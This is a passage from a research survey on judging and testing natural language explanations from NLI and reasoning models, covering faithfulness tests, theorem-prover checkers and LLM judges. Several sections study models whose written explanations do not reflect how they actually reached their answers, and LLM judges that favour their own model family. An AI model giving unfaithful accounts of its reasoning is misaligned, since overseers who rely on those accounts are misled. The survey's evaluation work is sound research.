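4. It turns the proof into a true-or-false question, an explanation and an answer.

One question is whether it is true that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. In symbols, the proof is:

cat(Fae) ∧ ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)) ⇒ carnivore(Fae)

carnivore(Fae) ∧ ∀x(carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) ⇒ ¬herbivorous(Fae)

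The sentences follow a small grammar, so a program can also convert a model's explanation back into a proof. The program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, skips anything, and leads towards the goal. Saparov and He call a step misleading if it follows from the text but doesn't lead towards the goal. For example, "Fae is a carnivore, every carnivore is a mammal, so Fae is a mammal" is misleading when the goal is to show that Fae isn't herbivorous.

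The dataset uses three kinds of world. In the true world, the categories match reality. In the false world, they have real names but random relations, so all mammals might be cats. In the fictional world, they have invented names such as "wumpus". Comparing a model's results across the three shows how much it relies on facts learned in training, which is hard to measure with natural questions or with Ye and Durrett's puzzles about invented people.

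The best model in 2022, text-davinci-002, wrote valid steps 93.2% of the time in the fictional world, even in five-step proofs. But its accuracy on five-step proofs fell to chance when the sentences were in the reverse order of the proof. In the true world, it did much better, and was no worse on five-step proofs than on three-step ones. When a proof failed, the first departure from the gold proof was usually a misleading step rather than an invalid one. These results are too old to show what models can do now, but misleading steps are still worth looking for, because a judge who checks only whether each step follows would pass all of them.

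Even when a program judges the explanations, someone has to choose the criteria. Saparov and He compared several definitions of a correct proof. The strictest, which allowed no skipped steps, matched the accuracy of the answers poorly. The most lenient, which they recommend, matched it best. It requires an unbroken path of valid steps from the facts to the conclusion but ignores errors elsewhere in the explanation.

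### Explanations written from templates

In *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhou and Tan (2021) added explanations to HANS, an existing NLI dataset. HANS consists of sentence pairs made from 118 templates, and many of the pairs trick models that expect a premise to entail any hypothesis made from its words. Zhou and Tan wrote an explanation template for each HANS template and called the result E-HANS.

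In one example, the premise is "if the psychologists ran, the programmers existed", and the hypothesis is "the psychologists ran". The explanation is that the programmers existed if the psychologists ran, and "we do not know whether the psychologists ran". The logic is right, but the wording is unnatural.

Templates make word overlap look like a better measure of explanations than it is. With 16 training examples per template, BLEU scores, which measure word overlap, were above 90 for familiar words and templates and above 60 for new templates. Yet a second model always chose labels better without the generated explanations than with them. When the test used unfamiliar words, 99% of the explanations from a model without e-SNLI training mentioned people or places that weren't in the input.

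In one example, the premise was about chaplains near a singer who needed an author, but the model's explanation was about psychologists, a musician, strategists, a writer and illustrators. The model had learned the phrasing of the templates but not how to fill them in with nouns from the premise. Either a person or a program that compared the nouns would detect this immediately.

### Exact or natural

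In PrOntoQA, each question has one proof, the label is correct by construction, and a program can check thousands of explanations. Nobody has to decide whether an unusual explanation also gives a good reason for the label, as judges of e-SNLI explanations often do.

Many of the faults in natural explanations can't occur in PrOntoQA. The text contains everything the proof needs, so a model never has to add, for example, that holding a stick involves using hands. The dataset also uses only one rule of inference, at most five steps and very plain sentences. If a model writes a good explanation in its own words and the grading program can't parse it, the steps count as wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can explain ordinary text, although a low score in a fictional world is a reason to suspect that the model relies on memory elsewhere.

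Natural datasets are still the better test of explanations meant for people, provided that the judges don't treat the gold explanation as the standard.

Researchers could also use generated explanations to test the judges. They could mix 20 or 30 into a hand-check, half of them with a known fault such as a missing or misleading step, and count how many faults each judge finds.

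## Testing whether a correct explanation is also faithful

A judge who catches every fault in an explanation can tell whether it gives a good reason for the label. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human judgement can't determine whether the model chose the label for that reason.

### Why reading an explanation isn't enough

To judge faithfulness by reading, a person would have to compare the explanation with the model's actual reasoning, but anyone who already understood that reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. In practice, people compare the explanation with what they consider a good reason, which measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg would also leave gold labels out of any faithfulness test, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should describe the mistake.

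Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

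The argument seems right for correct explanations, but reading a faulty one can reveal a little more. In the HotpotQA example about Atzerodt and Johnson, the explanation gave the right birth years, but the model still answered that the younger man was older. Either something other than the explanation produced the answer, or the model compared the years wrongly, and reading the explanation can't show which.

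A false explanation that supports the label is harder to interpret. If a model's explanation is that nobody can look and eat at the same time, the model may have chosen its label for that reason. The explanation would then be faithful and would reveal a fault in how the model chooses labels. Errors can therefore raise doubts about an explanation or a model, but a lack of errors doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful.

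### When the answer depends on the written steps

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) separate two meanings of "faithful" in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decides. It has causal faithfulness if it does so and the answer depends on the written text, which is possible only when the explanation comes before the answer.

Models depend on written reasoning more for some tasks than for others. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compares the accuracy of four language models when they answer directly and when they write out their reasoning first. On e-SNLI, average accuracy was 59.3% without the reasoning and 59.1% with it. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, it rose from 24.6% to 80.9% with the reasoning.

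Most of the right answers in mathematics depended on the model writing something first, so the text is better evidence of how the model reached them. Some sentences may still be unfaithful, since a model might need the intermediate numbers but not the reasons it gives for them. On e-SNLI, the models did just as well without written reasoning, so a reader has little reason to assume that the reasoning produced the label.

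### How wording can give the label away

In the explain-then-predict system for e-SNLI, the second network receives only the explanation, which seems to guarantee causal faithfulness. Camburu and colleagues argued that this justifies more trust that a correct label comes from the right reasons. But the network could label 96.83% of pairs correctly from the gold explanations alone, which suggests a problem with that inference.

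Some of that accuracy may come from the content of the explanations, but much of it probably comes from their wording. An explanation that begins "Just because" is almost certainly for a neutral pair, whatever follows. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) cites a list of templates that covers 97.4% of the explanations in the training set.

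Kumar and Talukdar argue that the first network has to infer the label before it can write an explanation in the right form. If it infers the label from a shortcut, such as the word "sleeping", the second network can still predict the label from the explanation's wording. The label would then depend on the explanation, but not on the reason it gives.

### Swapping the explanations in NILE

NILE generates an explanation for every label, so the wording no longer reveals which label is right. A second network scores each explanation together with the premise and hypothesis, and the highest score determines the label. The score is supposed to depend on whether the explanation fits the pair. However, the network can use the wording only to identify which label an explanation is for, such as entailment, and then score that label from the two sentences alone.

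Kumar and Talukdar trained one version of NILE with negative examples to discourage this shortcut, and another version without them. For an entailment pair, the first version had to score the pair's own explanation above entailment explanations from other pairs. Hand-checking did not distinguish the two versions, since about 91% of explanations were correct for each. The table shows how often each version chose the right label on SNLI's development set.

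| Input to the second network | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair and its explanations | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pair only | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Explanations only | 69.4% | 46.1% |
| Sentence pair and random explanations for the same labels | 88.1% | 35.3% |

Erasing the explanations lowers accuracy to about a third for both versions, but this doesn't show that either is faithful. The network scores each label from the sentence pair and that label's explanation, so without the explanations all three inputs are identical and get the same score. Accuracy would therefore fall this far even if the network had used the explanations only as markers for the labels.

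The version without negative examples even looks better in the third row, because its explanations alone lead to more correct labels. This shows that the explanations contain clues to the label, but not that the network uses the reasons they give when it also has the sentence pair.

In the last row, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label. For example, a pair about dogs on a beach might get "A violin is an instrument" as its entailment explanation. This keeps the label's typical wording but removes the relevant reason. Accuracy barely changed for the version without negative examples, so it had made little use of the reasons. The other version fell almost to chance, so its labels depended on whether the explanations matched the pair.

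That match could still be shallow. A random explanation usually mentions the wrong people and objects, so the network could reject it by comparing nouns. Training with negative examples also gave the network practice at almost exactly what the test measures. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the network may have learned other shortcuts. A harder test would keep the nouns and break the reasoning, for example by replacing "Dogs are animals" with "Animals are dogs".

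### Inserting a word

Most models don't have a separate network that reads the explanation, so researchers edit the model's input instead. An example from Atanasova and colleagues shows what this can add to a hand-check. The premise describes a man in glasses and a ragged costume playing guitar and singing with a drummer. The hypothesis is that a man with glasses and a disheveled outfit is playing a guitar and singing along with a drummer.

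1. The model labels the pair entailment and explains, "A ragged costume is a disheveled outfit."
2. The researchers insert a word into the hypothesis, which now has "a semi-formal drummer".
3. The model changes its label to neutral and explains, "Not all ragged costumes are disheveled."
4. The researchers look for the inserted word in the new explanation. It isn't there, so they count the explanation as unfaithful.

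A judge who saw only the edited pair might accept the second explanation, since one good argument is enough to justify a neutral label. But the costume didn't prevent entailment before the edit changed the drummer.

Atanasova and colleagues tested four systems built on T5. For each pair, they tried up to 16 random insertions and another 16 from a trained editing model. On e-SNLI, at least one insertion changed the label for 61% to 67% of pairs. In about half of those cases, the new explanation didn't mention the inserted text. They found an unfaithful explanation for 31% to 37% of all pairs. Because they searched for failures and would probably have found more with more insertions, these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

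An explanation can always pass the test by copying the whole input, because the copy includes the inserted word. The test also counts a change in probability from 49% to 51% as important if it changes the label, but does not count a rise from 1% to 49%.

Siegel and colleagues fix both problems by measuring whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They calculate a word's influence from the model's probabilities for each label before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

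influence = ½ × Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

If the probability of "neutral" falls from 80% to 10% and that of "contradiction" rises from 10% to 80%, the word's influence is 0.7. The final score is the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. A score of 0 means that readers can't infer anything about a word's influence from whether the explanation mentions it.

When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, it scored 0.411 on e-SNLI but only 0.083 on the common-sense questions in ECQA. Under the original test, ECQA looked slightly better, with 24.1% of explanations counted as unfaithful against 29.3% on e-SNLI. ECQA explanations often repeat much of the question, so they mention both influential and unimportant words.

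### Rebuilding the input and looking for contradictions

Atanasova and colleagues' other test turns the stated reason into a new sentence pair. In one example, the premise is that people are talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model labels this neutral because "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then make "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis. The model labels this new pair entailment, so the reason it gave for "neutral" doesn't lead it to that label.

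This works only when the explanation contains two usable sentences. "A ragged costume is a disheveled outfit", for example, yields only two noun phrases. The researchers could rebuild 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI pairs, and the label changed for 8% to 10% of all pairs, or roughly a fifth of those they could rebuild. (They report up to 14% in the text, but the highest figure in their table is 9.7%.) *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also edits the input to match the explanation. If the explanation is that a dog is an animal, replacing "dog" with "animal" in the hypothesis should produce entailment.

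The two explanations of the ragged costume also contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for such contradictions automatically in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. They wrote the opposite of an explanation by removing a "not" or switching to another label's template. They trained a second model to suggest a hypothesis that might lead the original model to produce this opposite, then gave the original model that hypothesis with the same premise.

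Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the model first explained that "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis became "The guy is outside", it labelled the pair a contradiction because "Snowboarding is not done outside." The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test examples. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found that 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests that about 443 of the pairs are usable. They also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none.

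A contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The model may have relied on opposite beliefs about snowboarding in the two cases. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the problem would be in how the model decides.

### Planting a mistake in the reasoning

Newer tests alter the model's reasoning itself. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) had OpenAI's o3 write flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, logic and law. They placed this text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the planted reasoning pointed to a different answer than the model's original reasoning had.

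To count as faithful, a model has to meet three conditions:

- Its reasoning and answer agree in the original run.
- They also agree after the intervention, or the model explains why it changed course.
- The new reasoning or the new answer differs from the original.

If the right answer to a problem is five and the planted reasoning leads to fifteen, a model that follows that reasoning and answers fifteen is wrong but faithful. If the model instead answers five without commenting on the planted reasoning, it is unfaithful despite being right, because its answer doesn't follow from the text before it.

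The third condition is questionable. A model that points out the planted mistake and returns to its original reasoning and answer has behaved sensibly, and its text shows why it returned to them. But the formula, taken literally, classifies the model as unfaithful because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. Faithfulness ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, it was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). In most failures, the model's reasoning and answer didn't match after the intervention. Han and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics force models to repair errors, and that models often leave the repairs unstated.

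After adjusting for model and task, accuracy and faithfulness were barely correlated (0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31). Adding reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded right answers and the required format lowered faithfulness in two model families, from about 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other.

These figures describe how models respond to reasoning that someone else wrote. A model might follow its own reasoning more closely, so 49.7% isn't the share of ordinary explanations that are unfaithful.

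### When faithfulness measures disagree

Two measures of faithfulness can give very different results for the same model. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* reports results from two such measures on e-SNLI. One adds a hint towards a particular answer and checks whether the explanation reflects the hint. The other, CC-SHAP, comes from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023). It hides parts of the input to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions on a scale from −1 to 1.

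| Model | Faithful in the hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.6% | 0.742 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0% | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, one compressed version | 41.8% | 0.895 |

The larger Llama model looks much more faithful than the smaller one in the hint test, but no different on CC-SHAP. Compressing Qwen2.5 14B more than halves its result on one of these measures and improves it on the other. A high score in the hint test may also have little to do with explanations, because in the test's original form a model fails only if the hint changes its answer. A model that ignores hints therefore passes regardless of how it explains its answers.

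*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* found that two other measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. One rewrites the explanation to support a different label and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The other averages three scores, including one from a similar rewriting test, and counts the top quarter of explanations as faithful. That cutoff may cause some of the disagreement. For example, if the first measure counted three quarters of the explanations as faithful, the two would disagree on at least half.

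The study also put explanations into prompts as worked examples, to see which kinds helped models choose the right answer. On e-SNLI, average accuracy was 72.6% with human explanations, 71.1% with the model's own and 72.4% with none. Choosing the model's most faithful explanations instead of random ones added less than one point by either measure. An explanation's usefulness as an example is therefore weak evidence of its faithfulness.

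### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests, including their own, measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. A model could use one internal process to choose labels and another to write explanations, and its labels and explanations could still agree in every test. When the researchers ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results.

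They do accept that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, so failing a test would count against an explanation, even though passing couldn't prove it faithful. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give reasons to doubt failed tests too. A model can answer differently when given the same input twice, or when someone removes a comma. Edited sentences can also be so unnatural that the model behaves in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

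Atanasova and colleagues concede that an inserted word might change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the text. An explanation that names that other part could be faithful without mentioning the inserted word. They expect this to be rare, but they didn't test it.

Researchers can answer some of these objections with controls. They can run the unedited input several times and insert words that shouldn't matter, then count how often the label changes anyway. They can also look inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another to see what changes. This requires access to the model's internals, and researchers still have to decide how closely the processes behind the answer and the explanation must match.

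Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than expecting perfect faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined search will always find some mismatch. Results are also clearer when researchers name the test they used. For example, "the explanation mentioned the inserted word in half of the cases" is more informative than "half of the explanations were faithful".

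Testing is most useful for explanations that judges have already accepted, because reading can't reveal anything more about them. In an invented example, the premise is "A woman is playing the violin", the hypothesis is "The woman is sleeping", and the model correctly answers contradiction. In the table, we assume that we know what led the model to this label. The last column shows the model's label after we change the premise to "A woman is napping on a sofa".

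| Explanation is | What led to the label | Explanation | Label after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and faithful | Playing the violin means being awake | "Someone playing the violin is awake." | Entailment |
| Correct but unfaithful | "Sleeping" is common in contradictions | "Someone playing the violin is awake." | Contradiction |
| Incorrect but faithful | "Sleeping" is common in contradictions | "The hypothesis says 'sleeping', so it must be a contradiction." | Contradiction |
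| Incorrect and unfaithful | "Sleeping" is common in contradictions | "Women never sleep." | Contradiction |

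## Combining hand-checks with automatic checkers

A few judges can read several hundred explanations, but a language model can write thousands in an hour. Automatic checkers can cover all of them but also make mistakes, so judges still have to check a random sample to estimate how often the checkers are wrong.

How much of the checking can be automated depends on the form of the explanations. When the form is fixed, as in Ye and Durrett's puzzles, a program can check every statement against the text by exact matching. For free text, a language model can translate the sentences into logic, and a theorem prover can then test whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the premises are true. A language model can judge both whether the premises are true and whether they support the conclusion, but its judgment may be wrong.

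### From sentences to a proof

In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) combined language models with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, tests an explanation and tries to repair it if the proof fails.

In one example, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background, and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation is "A violin is an instrument." The system works in five steps:

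1. **Translate.** A language model turns the explanation into an axiom, which the prover takes as true: ∀x: violin(x) → instrument(x). The premise becomes an assumption, that a woman x is the agent of a playing event e and a violin y is its patient. The hypothesis becomes the goal, that some woman is the agent of a playing event whose patient is an instrument.
2. **Fix the syntax.** Isabelle reports errors such as a missing bracket, and the model gets up to three attempts to correct them.
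3. **Plan the proof.** The model sketches the argument in ordinary language, notes which explanatory sentences it needs, and writes formal proof steps.
4. **Check the proof.** Isabelle tests each step. Here y is a violin, so by the axiom it is an instrument, and the goal follows.
5. **Rewrite if a step fails.** The model receives the failed step and the sentences it relied on, rewrites the explanation and starts again, for at most ten rounds.

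The violin explanation needed no rewriting, but another one from e-SNLI did. Its premise is that a woman in glasses peruses a photo album, and its hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book." The human explanation is that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. After the proof failed, the model split the explanation into two sentences, one stating that a woman can be referred to as a lady and the other that a photo album is a type of book. This failed too, because nothing linked perusing an album to being "with" it. In the next round, the model added that a woman perusing a photo album is with a book, and the proof succeeded.

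### Why sound explanations fail

The 300 starting explanations came from the datasets themselves, 100 each from e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree. With GPT-4 as the language model, the share that the prover accepted rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree. The higher figures are for explanations that GPT-4 had rewritten, so they don't measure the quality of the datasets.

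The lower figures are for the original explanations, but they are well below the rates Valentino and colleagues found by hand, where 63% of explanations were valid for e-SNLI, 25% for QASC and 39% for WorldTree. If those rates also hold for the new samples, the prover at first accepted at most 57% of the valid explanations from e-SNLI, 47% of those from QASC and 5% of those from WorldTree. These estimates are rough because the hand-checked samples had only about 50 explanations each.

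Some of the gap arises because human judges, unlike a prover, read charitably, but much of it comes from translation. Only 7% of e-SNLI explanations ended up valid when Llama 2 70B did all the language work. That rose to 65% when GPT-4 did the translation and Llama 2 still planned the proofs and rewrote the explanations. The problem is worst on WorldTree, probably because its explanations have up to 16 sentences and one bad translation can break a proof.

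A pair about a bartender shows how this happens. The premise describes a male bartender "dressed in all black", and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The human explanation was "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black." The model translated this as a claim that there exists a bartender who is a person wearing black. That claim doesn't establish that the bartender in the premise is a person, so the proof failed.

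The model then wrote that a bartender is a person, and that a person wearing black is in black. Any reader would accept this second version, but it also failed, because the premise used "dressed" where the explanation used "wearing", and the translation treated these as unrelated predicates. Changing "wearing" to "dressed" made the third version pass, although its reasoning was no better.

A bad explanation can also pass the check because of how it was translated, since the prover checks only the formulas. In the photo album example, the last English sentence is that the woman is with a book, but its formula means only that she is with the album. That difference is harmless, but a translation would cause a problem if the formula included a claim that wasn't in the sentence and the proof relied on it.

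Repeated attempts make a flawed explanation more likely to pass. If it had a 5% chance of passing in each round, and the rounds were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. A model can also make any proof succeed by adding a sentence that merely restates the inference.

Quan and colleagues therefore had people check whether the rewritten explanations were true and whether they just repeated the premise and hypothesis. All the explanations for e-SNLI and WorldTree were consistent with common knowledge. On QASC, one of GPT-4's 55 explanations (1.82%) contained a false sentence. One false sentence in the study defined all tetrapods as having four limbs, which wrongly excludes snakes. Explanations that just repeated the premise and hypothesis were rare, though more common on WorldTree. These results are reassuring about the rewriting, but the check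 didn't cover the explanations that the prover had rejected.

### A more careful translation

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents this system's successor, Faithful-Refiner. Before translating a sentence into a formula, the language model now identifies the subject and object, so that the right person is the agent. It then checks each "all" and "some" against general knowledge to catch errors such as a formula in which all animals are mammals.

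The system also tries to prove "false" from the axioms. If it succeeds, the axioms contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of the hypothesis would then be worthless. When a proof of the hypothesis fails, the model gets more detailed feedback about the failed step.

The table compares the two systems, both using the language model DeepSeek-V3, on 100 explanations per dataset. "First" is the percentage that the prover accepted before any rewriting, and "final" is the percentage accepted after up to ten rounds.

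| Dataset | Explanation-Refiner, first | Explanation-Refiner, final | Faithful-Refiner, first | Faithful-Refiner, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 25 | 69 | 41 | 95 |
| QASC | 4 | 38 | 17 | 90 |
| WorldTree | 3 | 31 | 7 | 73 |

The final figures are much better, but the first ones are still below the rates found by hand, especially on WorldTree. Faithful-Refiner is therefore better at repairing explanations than at measuring how many were valid to begin with. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer translation errors.

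A prover can accept more explanations even when the translations get worse. Quan and colleagues switched off the check on "all" and "some", then inspected 100 translated problems by hand. On QASC, the share with errors in translating these words rose by 10 points to 35%. Yet the prover accepted slightly more explanations, 93% instead of 90%, so only the people reading the formulas could see the problem.

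### Proving a model's own reasoning

The two refiners start from explanations that people wrote, whereas *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) uses a theorem prover to check reasoning that language models wrote. In its system, MATP, GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and every reasoning step together. The prover, Vampire, then labels each step true if the premises prove it, false if they refute it, and unknown if they do neither. Finally, MATP checks whether the true steps are enough to settle the conclusion.

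This last check catches answers that are right by accident. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether "Fiona is not big" follows. It correctly proved that Anne is big and then gave the right answer about Fiona, even though none of the steps in its proof supported that answer.

Zheng and colleagues ran MATP on 10,830 answers from ten models across three datasets. PrOntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter use simple, regular sentences, while people wrote FOLIO in more natural language. Three of the researchers labelled the steps of 200 answers per dataset by hand. The table gives each checker's F1 score against these labels, averaged over the three verdicts, with 100 for a perfect match.

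| | PrOntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, asked directly | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| Answers MATP could not process | 1.0% | 1.2% | 31.9% |

The prover helps a lot, since GPT-4o does much worse on its own than as MATP's translator. The two models that gave verdicts directly often rejected correct steps when the inference was implicit, and confused "false" with "unknown".

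But MATP gave no verdict on almost a third of the FOLIO answers. It stops if three translations in a row either fail to run or lead to a verdict on the conclusion that contradicts the gold label. A wrong gold label can therefore make it reject a good translation, and Zheng and colleagues found several mislabelled FOLIO problems. The remaining answers are probably easier to translate, so the results for them may not hold for the rest.

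Some errors also get past this filter. One model wrote "A pet dog is a type of pet", which is true by definition. GPT-4o translated it as "every dog is a pet". That doesn't follow from the premises, so MATP marked a sound step as unknown.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Many studies score each explanation with an automatic metric. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) tested whether differences in these scores matter to readers. Crowdworkers rated explanations from seven models and from e-SNLI itself for the same 100 pairs. Each explanation got five ratings on each of four questions, including whether it was correct.

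The models differed by up to about 3 points in label accuracy, 10 points in BLEU and 0.31 in BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings. On each metric, the two models furthest apart did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. In two other pairs of models, workers found one model's explanations correct significantly more often than the other's. A study of 100 examples could have missed small differences, and the researchers discarded 31% of the responses because workers had entered them too quickly. Still, a 10-point lead in BLEU is poor evidence that readers will find a model's explanations better.

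Metrics that don't need a gold explanation can do better. Yang and colleagues used an automatic metric called the Acceptability score on their 19 datasets. It comes from a language model trained on the crowdworkers' verdicts that Wiegreffe and colleagues collected. The score correlated with human ratings at 0.48, higher than three more general checkers: Themis (0.387), TigerScore (0.219 in absolute value) and Auto-J (0.123).

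The Acceptability score can identify very bad systems but can't reliably rank similar ones. The same model came last in both the human ratings and the Acceptability scores. But people rated a T5 model trained on all of e-FEVER at 0.653 and an OLMo model trained on 128 e-SNLI examples per label at 0.643, while their Acceptability scores were 0.309 and 0.491. The score's training on SNLI may explain part of this difference.

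### Models that check explanations

*EVADE* replaces the human annotators in both rounds of VariErr with four models, which write explanations for the same 500 pairs and score them from 0 to 1. A label counts as an error if none of its explanations scores above a threshold.

The models were far less selective than people. They generated explanations for nearly all three labels of every pair, while people explained 1.76 labels on average and still accepted 1.50 after the second round. Before any filtering, about half of the models' labels were among those people had accepted, the same share as accepting all three labels for every pair would give.

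Filtering helped, but many wrong labels still passed. In its best setting for finding errors, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 2.33 labels per pair. At most 64% of these could be right by the human standard, even if they included every label that people accepted. Raising the threshold removed more bad labels, but above about 0.7 it also removed many good ones. Passing most human-approved labels is therefore weak evidence that a filter separates good labels from bad ones.

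A clearer test is to have Llama rank the labels from most to least suspicious. Of the top 100, 31 were among the 129 errors that people had found in their own work, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. The ranking could help judges decide which labels to reread first, but it would not justify deleting labels without rereading them.

The models also gave lower scores when they scored competing explanations together. Llama's average fell from 0.85 for explanations judged alone to 0.65 for those judged alongside its other explanations for the same pair. A checker that scores one explanation at a time may therefore be too lenient.

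A checker can be useful for cleaning training data even if it doesn't agree closely with judges. Removing the VariErr labels that Llama rejected helped a smaller model, RoBERTa, predict the most common label on other pairs. Its F1 score rose from 0.625 to 0.676, while removing the errors that people had found lowered it to 0.613. However, RoBERTa became slightly less accurate at predicting how people's labels would be distributed.

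Models are also poor, on average, at recognizing when their own explanations are incomplete. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write answers with a specified kind of reason, then judge whether each answer matched the specification. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average agreement was 0.66 for right answers with right reasons, 0.58 for right answers with wrong reasons, and −0.08 for right answers with incomplete reasons. This is a serious limitation because missing steps were the most common error that Golovneva and colleagues found.

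A model's agreement with itself isn't a sign of reliability either. In a medical test, models with higher self-agreement reproduced more mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted for medical knowledge. With only ten models, the result is an association and doesn't establish a cause, and a tendency to answer "yes" could account for some of the agreement. But a model that misunderstands a concept can easily make a mistake and then approve it for the same reason.

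Models that check other models' work can also give convincing reasons for bad verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compare 2,205 pairs of responses to general requests in seven languages. People had already chosen the better response, or a tie, on five criteria such as truthfulness. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have agreed with them 66.0% of the time, partly because people called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. On F1, which gives rare verdicts more weight, Gemini beat this baseline by much more, 49.4 to 28.3.

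Asking the models for reasons didn't reliably improve their agreement with people, and the reasons often supported the model's verdict even when people disagreed with it. A majority vote of the five best models didn't beat Gemini alone. Ten of the twelve models also preferred longer responses more often than people did, and many favoured responses from their own model family. The models weren't judging NLI explanations, but anyone using a model to check those should test for the same biases. Results also varied by language, so checking a model on English examples can't establish how well it works in Yoruba.

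### Correcting the accepted rate

If judges have measured how often a checker is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct its results. This takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct explanations that the checker accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. The checker's accepted rate then has two parts:

accepted rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

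Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (accepted rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of explanations, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true share of correct explanations is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 explanations, about 727 would then be correct. The checker would accept about 691 of those and 109 of the 273 incorrect ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

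The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the checker's sensitivity and specificity. If judges read 200 random explanations, only about 55 will be incorrect, so the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.47 to 0.73. That uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 64% to 78%. Counting the correct explanations among the 200 would give a smaller margin of error, about 6 points either way. The correction is therefore most useful when a large earlier study has already measured the checker's sensitivity and specificity on the same kind of material.

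### Prediction-powered inference

When judges have read a random sample from the set they want to measure, prediction-powered inference makes better use of it. The method starts with the checker's average over the whole set and adds its average error on the hand-checked sample:

true rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ f(x) + (1/n) × Σ (y − f(x))

Here N is the number of explanations that only the checker has scored, and n is the number that judges have also read. The checker's verdict f(x) and the judges' verdict y are each 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

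Suppose the checker accepts 80% of 10,000 explanations, and judges read another 200 from the same source. They find that it wrongly accepted 22 and wrongly rejected 7. The correction is (7 − 22) / 200, or −7.5 points, so the estimated share of correct explanations is 72.5%.

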